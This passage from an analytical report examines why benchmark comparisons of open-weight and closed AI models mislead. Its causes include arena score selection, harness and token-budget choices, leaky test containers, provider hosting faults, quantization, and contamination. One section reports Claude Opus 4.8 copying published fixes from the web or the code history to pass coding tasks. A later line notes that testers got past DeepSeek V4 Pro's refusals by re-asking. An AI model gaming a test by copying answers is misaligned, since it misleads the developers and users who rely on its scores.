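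To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They did, but a developer who picks the best of several scores exploits that kind of random variation. With margins of about 21 points, each rating has a standard error of about 11, so choosing the better of two identical copies raises the reported rating by about six points on average.

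LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues state in one place that testing 10 versions raised the top rating by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

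The best-of-N calculation supports a figure close to LMArena's. On a rating scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, 3,000 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about six points. Picking the best of 50 such scores would add about 14 points. For comparison, the identical copies were 17 points apart.

LMArena also argued that the excess fades as new votes arrive after release, which is true as long as the site keeps collecting votes on the same model. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. But the software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's initial replies ignored the unpublished scores. Those scores would help outsiders judge how much of a high rating was luck.

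### Closed developers select too

Much of the evidence of selection on LMArena concerns closed models. Almost all of the private versions that Singh and colleagues traced to Google were from its closed Gemini family. They also estimated that closed models received 61% of the site's data, which developers can use to tune later models to voters' preferences. In their experiment, training a model on a mixture with 70% arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

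The announcements in Baack and colleagues' study are weak evidence for the opposite. Of the benchmarks used for open-weight models, 39% appeared in only one release, compared with 24% for closed models. This could mean that open-weight developers search harder for favourable tests, but there were also many more open-weight releases, with more varied purposes. Neither study shows which group gains more from selection.

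Even if open-weight and closed developers are equally selective about which tests they publish, the resulting biases may not cancel out. Each developer chooses tests on which its own model compares well with its rivals, so tables from open-weight developers tend to understate the gap and tables from closed developers tend to overstate it. An analyst who takes both the open-weight scores and the rivals' scores from one open-weight announcement gets only the bias that understates the gap.

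Developers often have good reasons for their choices. A company has little reason to highlight a coding model's scores on history questions, and dropping a test that every leading model has nearly solved makes an announcement more informative. LMArena argues that testing several versions before release helps developers find their best model, which also benefits users. Selection becomes a problem when readers treat a table designed to show a model's strengths as a measure of its general ability.

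### Choosing the tests in advance

The simplest protection against selective reporting is to name the tests before seeing any results, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and then publish all the results. A full commitment would also name the rival models, the model version and the number of runs. Otherwise, a developer could report every listed test but still choose the rivals, version or runs that made its model look best.

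Singh and colleagues proposed similar rules for LMArena. Developers would have to leave every score permanently public, including those of unreleased versions, and could test only a limited number of versions at once, for example three. A developer could still release the version with the luckiest score, but readers could correct for that because they would know that a rating was the best of 27 and how widely the other 26 varied.

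A tester can commit to its tests in advance and still choose them badly. If Moonshot had committed to publishing its 35 results a year before K3 existed, two thirds of them would still have come from vision and agentic tests, and none would have measured cyber capability. Two testers who commit honestly to different suites can find different lags, so each has to explain why its tests represent the abilities that matter. A tester can also still give one model a better harness or a larger token budget, unless the commitment covers those too.

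Developers can also tune a model to a fixed list of tests. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an in-house suite of 26 tasks and 1,800 questions. After each round of testing, the developers study where the model fails, improve it and test it again. They credit this cycle for A.X K2's gains over its predecessor. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it makes the suite a poor guide to performance on tasks the developers were not watching. An outside tester can reduce this problem by committing to a suite privately, keeping a dated record as proof, and publishing the list only with the results. Developers then know which tests to prepare for, so this works for only one release unless the tester replaces the tests or keeps the questions secret.

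## How the test software and token budget change scores

Even when a tester names the tests in advance, the software used to run them, called a harness, can change scores a great deal. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Most measured effects are smaller, typically about 2 to 25 points on tests where a model uses tools over many steps, for both closed and open-weight models. These effects distort the gap most when an analyst compares scores from different harnesses.

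### One programming task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a good example because several testers have described their set-ups in detail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a newer test because of contamination, but the two tests are run in much the same way.

Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark's makers collected bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 popular Python projects. For each bug, the model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. The tester withholds the human fix and two groups of automated tests: those that failed because of the bug, and those that already passed and should still pass after the fix.

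Some of the 500 tasks don't run reliably on every tester's computers, so testers leave them out. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch uses 484 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. This usually makes little difference. Without the 16 tasks Epoch excludes, GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark's own leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%. At worst, a model that scored 75% on 477 tasks would fail the other 23, which would lower its score to 71.6% on the full set.

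The tester then places the code in a container, a closed-off software environment with the right version of every component. Epoch cuts the container off from the internet and deletes all code history from after the bug report, because the model could otherwise look up the human fix in either place.

Next, the harness gives the model its instructions and tools. Epoch tells the model in its prompt not to change the tests. Without that warning, a model might repair the bug correctly but rename a function, and the original tests would fail. Epoch's tools are a command line and two file editors, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. A model trained with different tools may do worse with these. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools in their harness at all, and so did not complete the task.

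The harness now sends the conversation to the model, runs the command the model requests, adds the result and sends everything again. The tester decides whether the model can still see its earlier reasoning and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it may use before it must stop. Because each call resends the growing conversation, the total text the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Epoch allows 2 million new tokens and 20 million repeated tokens, and has seen models reach these limits only when something went wrong, such as a model getting stuck in a loop.

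Finally, the tester runs the two groups of tests on the model's code. These tests can be too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) describes a method for adding tests. The added tests exposed 169 wrong fixes that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, and correcting those results changed the ranking of 24.4% of leaderboard entries.

Passing the tests also doesn't mean a project would accept the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human fixes. METR therefore reports results relative to that baseline, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%. Lenient grading distorts the gap between frontier and open-weight models only if one group's passing fixes are worse than the other's.

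In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its harness, containers and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. Epoch reran key models and removed the older results from its default chart. Scores from before and after the upgrade are not comparable.

### When the container holds the answer

A faulty container can inflate a model's score. In January 2026, IQuestLab lowered the SWE-bench Verified score of its open-weight model IQuest-Coder from 81.4% to 76.2%, according to AiCybr's review *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The first run had used outdated containers in which the model could read later versions of the code, including the fixes.

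IQuestLab's own page, *IQuest-Coder-V1 Model Family Update*, gives the 76.2% figure but doesn't mention a correction. On Hacker News, a member of the SWE-bench team confirmed the flaw in the containers, calling it "simply a classic bug", and said that the team had patched it. IQuestLab had published the full logs of its runs, which a commenter in another Hacker News thread took as a sign of an honest mistake.

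Closed models exploit leaky containers too. Cursor, a maker of coding software, examined logs of Claude Opus 4.8 working on a set of public programming tasks. In 57% of the runs the model found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word, and in 9% it searched the code history for the fix. When Cursor blocked both routes, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro, the newer test that OpenAI recommends, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to GMagazine's summary of the study. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7 points. A developer that seals the container properly can therefore report a lower score than a less careful rival whose model is equally good.

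### Points or per cent

Published figures for how much the test software changes a score are often in "per cent", which could mean either percentage points or a percentage of the original score. The distinction matters most when scores are low. For example, a rise from 20% to 30% is an increase of 10 percentage points, or 50% of the original score.

Epoch AI reports that using the Chinese developer MiniMax's own interface changed its model's score by 23 points on tau-bench, a test in which the model serves a simulated customer. The original figures from MiniMax (2025) are for a later version, Tau², and compare runs that kept the model's earlier reasoning with runs that discarded it. The two descriptions are related because the widely used interface that Epoch compared with MiniMax's has no standard way to send earlier reasoning back to the model.

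| Model | Test | What changed | Scores (%) | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | Tau² | Kept earlier reasoning | 64 to 87 | 23 | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2 | BrowseComp (web research) | Kept earlier reasoning | 31.4 to 44.0 | 12.6 | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2 | SWE-bench Verified | Kept earlier reasoning | 67.2 to 69.4 | 2.2 | 3% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | Different harness | 33 to 57.6 | 24.6 | 75% |
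| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | Different harness | 23 to 33.2 | 10.2 | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | Different harness | 62.3 to 70.2 | 7.9 | 13% |

The last three rows come from Brand and Denain and describe models from 2024 and 2025. They say a good harness can raise performance by up to 20%, which doesn't match the largest rise in either column. The R1-0528 row also combines their result with a higher one from DeepSeek, so something besides the harness may have contributed to the rise.

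Epoch AI reports that changing the harness shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, but it does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If they are percentage points, the largest shift is 4 points greater for Kimi K2 Thinking, the open-weight model. If they are relative and both models score 60% with their worst harness, the shifts are 6.6 and 9 points, a difference of 2.4 points. The open-weight model is more sensitive on either reading, but the comparison covers one model from each group and uses the largest difference Epoch reported for each.

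Epoch also cites OpenAI's report that its newer interface improved scores on the same test by up to 3%, again without specifying whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. The difference is small here, since a relative rise of 3% from a score of 70% would be 2.1 points. MiniMax found an effect of about the same size on SWE-bench Verified.

A prompt can change a score even if it gives no help with the content. For three mathematics tests, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from Z.ai that only tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. It found that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% with it, so the drop is about 5 to 10 percentage points whether the 5–10% is relative or absolute.

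That is enough to change the comparison with closed models. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 96.7% on the three tests, so GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead with Z.ai's prompt and would have been roughly 4 to 9 points behind without it. CAISI probably did not use the prompt for every model, because its scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match the ones it published in May, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

### CAISI's weighted token budget

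CAISI gives every model the same harness and the same budget on a given agentic test. The budget is 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, and 1 million on two harder tests, PortBench (translating programs between languages) and CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges). CAISI defines the total as

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning. Unique input counts each piece of text once, and total input counts it every time the model reads it. The first reading of a token therefore has a weight of 0.25, and each later reading has a weight of 0.02.

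These weights look like token prices. In CAISI's price list for its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, new input for GPT-5.4 mini costs 17% as much as output, and repeated input costs about 2% as much. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek charges 50% of the output price for new input and 0.4% for repeated input, so a budget based on DeepSeek's prices would give new input more weight and repeated input less.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens per turn and receives 2,000 tokens of new material, such as the contents of a file, and that its own writing does not count as unique input. After 107 turns it has written 107,000 tokens, which count in full. The 214,000 tokens of new material add about 49,000. The 17.2 million tokens it has read in total, mostly repeats, add about 345,000. The sum is just over 500,000, which uses up the budget. Doubling the budget would allow only about 50% more turns, because each turn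 uses more of the budget than the one before.

CAISI's budget allows fewer turns for models that reason at length. If the model writes 5,000 tokens per turn instead of 1,000, and the harness keeps all that text in the conversation, it gets only 54 turns. Under Epoch's limits, it would get about 76 turns at 5,000 tokens per turn and 116 at 1,000. CAISI's budget would therefore widen the gap if open-weight models needed more text than closed ones to solve the same task.

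CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and names the system prompt, the harness and the token budget as likely reasons. It does not estimate how much each contributes. Comparing CAISI's score for an open-weight model with the developer's score for a closed one will therefore make the gap look too large.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, reports in its opening that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, confirmed that score, but only with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people, not simply the share of games it completes.

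ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
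| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the standard harness at the highest. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model did not have to work out each game again at every step.

OpenAI had made the case for such settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that its products use these settings, so a test without them underestimates what customers get.

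That is a good argument for publishing the higher score, but not for comparing it with a rival's standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The mismatch inflated Astra's lead from 55 points to 92, and TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

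OpenAI also revised several other figures in the announcement. Fortune compared archived copies and found that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours and later returned to 4.2%. Sol's score on a version of ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might reverse that change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Some revisions favoured rivals, including two Anthropic models that gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health benchmark.

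OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run. This could account for many of the changes between the draft that journalists received and the published announcement, but it is unlikely to explain why a rival's mathematics score fell by almost ten points. According to a note on the announcement, each score is the highest at any effort level. The draft gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort. The published figure is close to the result at high effort, which was the best of the six, so OpenAI may have switched to the run that happened to score highest.

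### o3 on FrontierMath

An earlier discrepancy in a closed model's scores is harder to explain. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased reasoning model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems on FrontierMath. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power per problem. They had also used different versions of the test, OpenAI's with 180 problems and Epoch's with 290. The o3 that OpenAI released was also a different model from the one it had tested in December. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the 15-point difference came from each cause.

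OpenAI's December figure may have been accurate for the model and set-up it used. But anyone who took 25% as the score of the product released in April would have overstated closed models' lead. Meta's Llama 4 announcement had the opposite effect, because it used an unreleased version that made an open-weight model look better.

### One harness for all, or the best for each

Testers disagree about whether to give every model the same harness or let each use the one that suits it best. Using the same harness shows how models compare when they receive the same help, while choosing the best one for each model shows what people can achieve with it in practice. SWE-bench's maintainers run a "bash only" comparison, in which every model works through a plain command line in the same minimal harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

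Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the limits of what AI can do. It also warns that adapting the harness to each model can turn into tuning for the test. A developer who tries 20 harnesses and reports the best score benefits partly from luck, as does one who tries 20 model versions and reports the best.

A standard harness probably widens the gap on most programming tests. Epoch finds that the harness matters more for weaker models, and its editing tools follow the formats of two developers of closed models. But a standard harness can also narrow the gap, because many closed models hide their reasoning. A tester can preserve that reasoning only through the developer's interface, whereas any harness can access the reasoning of an open-weight model. *SWE-Effi* (2025) also reports that, with a limited token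 budget, the SWE-Agent harness scored 21.8% with the open-weight Qwen3-32B, but its effectiveness collapsed with the closed GPT-4o-mini.

Testing each model with its best harness probably favours closed developers, who can spend more on building one, until scores approach the maximum. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company's harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Opus 5 and Astra score more than 32 points apart with the standard harness but almost the same with tailored ones. Both are closed models, but a good enough harness could hide the gap between a closed model and an open-weight one in the same way.

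Comparing one model's best-harness score with another's worst distorts the gap most. Suppose GPT-5 leads Kimi K2 Thinking by 5 points when each uses its best harness, and that Epoch's figures mean the choice of harness changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi's by up to 15. GPT-5 then leads by 9 points if both use their worst harness. Kimi leads by 6 if an analyst compares its best score with GPT-5's worst, and GPT-5 leads by 20 if the analyst compares its best score with Kimi's worst. Tables that copy rivals' scores from other reports, as many open-weight developers' tables do, can contain such mismatches even if every score is correct.

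The best harness is more relevant than a standard one for estimating how long defenders have to prepare, because attackers will use whatever software works and can keep improving it after the developer publishes the weights. A test with a standard harness in the week of release will miss those later gains, so it can make a dangerous capability seem further away than it is.

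## How hosting affects the scores of open-weight models

Independent scores can also be wrong, and for open-weight models the errors mostly lower the score. To test a closed model, a tester sends questions to the developer's own service. To test an open-weight model, the tester has to host it or buy access from a provider, and either can introduce faults. With most providers, a model scores close to a correctly hosted copy, but with a few its score is lower by a fifth or more. Testing through one of those few will make open-weight models look much further behind than they are.

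### Epoch AI's provider experiment

Epoch AI measured the effect by running the same models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and keeping everything else constant. The models were gpt-oss-120b at each of its three reasoning levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch averaged four runs for each model and provider. Scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts, and Epoch traced many of the differences to specific faults:

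- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived in a short time (rate-limit errors), especially for GLM-4.6.
- Some sent back empty or cut-off answers even though the model had not reached its output limit.
- Some had a lower output limit than they advertised, which cut long answers short.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the right reasoning setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, so the model performed the same at all three levels.
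- A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

Epoch also dropped some providers because their token limits were too low for the test. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA Diamond properly, and Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras allowed fewer.

Nearly all these faults lower scores, because a missing or unfinished answer counts as wrong and a fault seldom turns a wrong answer into a right one. Scores would fall less in a careful test than they did in the experiment, where Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. For its published scores, Epoch normally makes sure that no errors remain.

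How a tester treats failed requests can greatly affect a model's score. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows that in November 2026 the provider DeepInfra failed 31.6% of requests, yet its copy of the model was 98% as accurate as a correctly hosted one. A tester who marked every failed request wrong would lower a true score of 80% to 55%. With three retries, only about 1% of questions would go unanswered if failures were independent, but a rate limit often blocks the retries too. Retries also don't help when a provider ignores the reasoning setting, because the answer it returns looks normal.

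Epoch found that providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, a newer model, than established models such as Qwen3. Providers tend to fix serving bugs over time, but testers want to publish soon after a release, when scores are most likely to be too low.

### The same model from different providers

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, 32 times per provider. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a median score of 93.3% (28 correct answers) at six providers and 80.0% (24) at Microsoft Azure. CompactifAI scored 36.7%, but it sells heavily compressed versions of models, so its score is weak evidence about ordinary hosting.

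Azure's low score came from an old version of vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models. This version did not apply the high reasoning effort setting, so the model always ran at medium effort. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure's score had reached 93.3%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August to regularly compare each provider's copy of a model with a reference copy that Artificial Analysis hosts from the official weights. The index averages three tests, covering tool use, hard academic questions and long documents. A result of 100% means that the provider's copy matches the reference.

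| Provider of gpt-oss-120b | AIME median, 15 August 2025 (%) | AIME median, 20 August 2025 (%) | Accuracy relative to reference, November 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92 |
| Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 | 81 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 | 90 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 | 104 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97 |
| Google Vertex | Not tested | 83.3 | 78 |

The scores in the last column come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but a provider's past results are a poor guide to its later ones. Amazon had the lowest score on 20 August 2025 and the highest in November 2026, while Together AI went from joint first to second-last of 15 providers.

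In November 2026, the median provider reached 98% of the reference. The mean was lower, at 95%, because a few providers did much worse than the rest. Suppose a closed model scores 80% and an open-weight model would score 75% if hosted correctly. A tester using the median provider would measure 73.5% for the open-weight model and a gap of 6.5 points instead of 5. With the worst provider, the score would be 58.5% and the gap 21.5 points. That is probably an extreme case, since Artificial Analysis chose questions that expose hosting faults.

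Hosting lowered scores for different reasons in different models. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-use test, compared with 37% for the reference, because they handled the model's tool requests differently. For GLM-5.2, the main problem was output limits, and the providers with the strictest limits scored half the reference or less on the hard academic questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much less affected. Most of its providers matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

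Self-hosting does not remove all variation, because the tester still has to choose the software that runs the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared six such programs on five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using the same weights, settings and hardware. On GPQA Diamond, the difference between the best and worst program ranged from about 3.5 to 8.6 points. The largest difference on any test was 16.6 points, on school-level mathematics, where one small model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama.

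Some of these differences raise scores. Qwen3 4B scored 38.9% on GPQA Diamond with the program llama.cpp and 35.9% with the reference. Programs round numbers slightly differently, which can change a word early in an answer and then everything after it. These errors should largely average out over many models, unlike the losses from cut-off answers. The leading open-weight models are also far larger than the ones in this study, so the effects on them may differ.

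### Number formats

Providers can also save memory and time by storing a model's parameters less precisely, which is called quantization. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. For example, rounding parameters between −1 and 1 to evenly spaced values creates an error of up to 0.004 with 8 bits and up to 0.067 with 4 bits. Real formats reduce this error by giving each small group of parameters its own scale.

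*Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* gives the model's file size as 594 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, compared with 1 terabyte for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct. Moonshot simulated the 4-bit rounding during the last part of training so that the model would still work well afterwards. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot did the same for Kimi K3, starting with the fine-tuning stage.

A 4-bit copy of Kimi K3 is therefore the model as its developer intended it, but a 4-bit copy of a model released with 16-bit parameters may have lost accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* accounts for this by running each reference model at the highest precision its developer recommends. The references for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 are mostly 4-bit, while GLM-5.3's is 8-bit.

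Even for a model released at higher precision, the format of a hosted copy does not by itself predict how much the score drops. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, the Chinese edition of its comparison of GLM-5.2 providers, lists two that label their copies FP4, a 4-bit format. DeepInfra's copy reached 73% of the reference and Nebius's reached 100%. Either DeepInfra quantized the model much less carefully than Nebius did, or its copy had some other problem.

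### Tools for checking providers

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Moonshot built a verifier after finding that Kimi K2 behaved inconsistently across providers. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of it, sends a provider a fixed set of prompts and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model calls tools at the same points and what it sends to them.

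Moonshot later released a broader version of its testing tool. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says users had reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, many of which came from wrong settings for the randomness of the model's answers. Moonshot began enforcing the right settings on its own service, but then found widespread differences between that service and other providers. The new tool's six checks cover settings, images, long answers, tool use and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

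Moonshot sells access to its models, so it benefits when customers distrust other providers. Its tool also uses Moonshot's own service as the standard for correctness. Artificial Analysis's self-hosted reference avoids both problems, but few testers can afford to run one for every model.

It is difficult to tell from a model's answers whether a provider has altered it without a reference copy for comparison. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier distinguished quantized copies of Llama 3 from the 16-bit original almost perfectly for the 70-billion-parameter version, but did no better than chance for the 8-billion-parameter version. Cryptographic methods can give much stronger guarantees, but only if the provider cooperates.

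### How CAISI checks its own hosting

CAISI downloads the weights and runs the models on its own cloud servers instead of using a provider. For GLM-5.2, it used an 8-bit version rather than the 16-bit original, because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its users. It also followed Z.ai's recommended settings for answer length, randomness, the system prompt and reasoning. To check this set-up for errors, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced only the GPQA score.

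This check is sensible, but on GPQA Diamond it would miss the tool-use faults that lowered some providers' scores for gpt-oss-120b. Such faults could have affected V4 Pro's scores on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, two of the three tests that CAISI singled out as showing the model's weaknesses. They could not explain its score on the third, ARC-AGI-2, which needs no tools. Reproducing one published score on an agentic test would have checked for these faults more directly.

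Using a developer's score to check the hosting is also partly circular. If a tester gets a lower score, the cause could be a hosting fault or inflation in the developer's score, and a tester who keeps adjusting the set-up until the scores match will never discover the inflation. Epoch describes trying to replicate known scores as a normal part of choosing a provider. If it chose providers this way for its GPQA audit, some of the close agreement on open-weight models was a result of that selection.

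Testers can't host a model themselves before its developer publishes the weights. UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, when its weights were still due for release. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on one benchmark of 41 tasks, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models.

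### Why private tests are more exposed

Using the developer's own service would avoid most hosting faults, but it would also send private test questions to the developer, which could keep them and train on them. Epoch notes that developers of open-weight models often offer weaker data protection than other providers. *How far behind are open models* reports that Epoch (for FrontierMath), METR (for its time-horizon tests) and the makers of the machine-learning test WeirdML all use other providers for this reason.

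This secrecy makes evaluations slower and less accurate. Epoch says that finding a provider that serves a model correctly is laborious and costly, and is one of the main reasons its evaluations of open-weight models take so long. Even after comparing several providers, a tester may miss a small loss of performance. Hosting the model privately would solve both problems, but the hardware is expensive. Artificial Analysis, for example, used eight NVIDIA B300 processors to run Kimi K3.

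The precaution affects only open-weight models. The owner of a private test has to send the questions to a service the developer controls or has authorised to test a closed model, so the closed model runs as intended, while the open-weight one may not. *How far behind are open models* points out that this would make the gap look too large, especially on private tests. Some of the extra gap on private tests could therefore come from poor hosting rather than from open-weight developers training for public tests.

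ARC Prize instead tests an open-weight model through the developer's service if there is one, and requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain the test data. Because the questions still leave ARC Prize's control, it calls this set of tasks "semi-private" and replaces the benchmark roughly once a year.

### Untuned models and disabled safeguards

A correctly hosted model may still score below its full ability. UK AISI expects its cyber tests to understate open-weight models slightly because it did no tuning specific to them, such as adapting the prompts or tools. If it did equally little tuning for closed models, some of this error cancels out when the two are compared. But most of the frontier models it has tested are closed, so its standard set-up may suit closed models better. Any remaining error makes the gap look too large, and attackers who adapt an open-weight model to their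 needs will get more out of it than UK AISI did.

CAISI also widens the measured gap, with good reason, by testing closed models without their system-level safeguards. These are separate filters that developers run on the public versions and that can block dangerous requests and answers. In its capability tests alongside GLM-5.2, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. UK AISI and CAISI did the same for the closed models they compared with Kimi K3.

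The gap measured with the frontier model's filters off is the right one for estimating when a capability will become available without safeguards, but it overstates the difference between what the public can do with each model today. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench with its filters off, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If the filters blocked half of GPT-5.5's successes, its public version would score about 20%, slightly below GLM-5.2.

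Testers without special access, by contrast, measure closed models with the filters on. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, for example, an older model answered some of the questions. This can lower the closed model's score and understate the gap in capability. CAISI and a commercial tester can therefore report different lags even if both run the open-weight model perfectly.

CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers train into models, whether open-weight or closed. Its results could therefore understate what an attacker could do with an open-weight model after removing them. The effect was probably small in the cyber tests, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to check the model's safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

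## Public tests, private tests and training for the test

Even with a fair harness and a well-hosted model, an independent tester can get a misleading score on a public test, because the developer may have trained the model for it. In May 2026 Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs the machine-learning test WeirdML, compared results on public and private tests in *How far behind are open models*. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the public tests and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Training for public tests probably explains some of the difference, but the two groups also measure different skills, and the public scores come from less reliable sources.

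### How training can inflate a test score

Contamination is the simplest way for a public test to produce inflated scores, because it lets a model recall leaked answers instead of working them out. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* cites an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

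A developer can also train a model on close imitations of a test, even if none of the answers have leaked. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the method. The developer has a model write new tasks in the style of the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the reasoning and repeats the process. This can produce millions of tasks, enough that even the hidden questions will resemble something the model has practised.

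*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured the effect of training on semantic duplicates, which match test questions in meaning but not in wording. Training on them raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control test stayed flat. A realistic number of duplicates also raised scores on held-out questions from the same benchmark. Gains on one programming test carried over to another, so this kind of training sometimes teaches a broader skill.

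The third cause is a general focus on tasks whose answers a program can check. These tasks are convenient for training and testing, so a developer who concentrates on them can raise public and private test scores by more than the model improves at ordinary work. Ihle speculates that the lag is therefore even longer on real-world tasks than on private tests.

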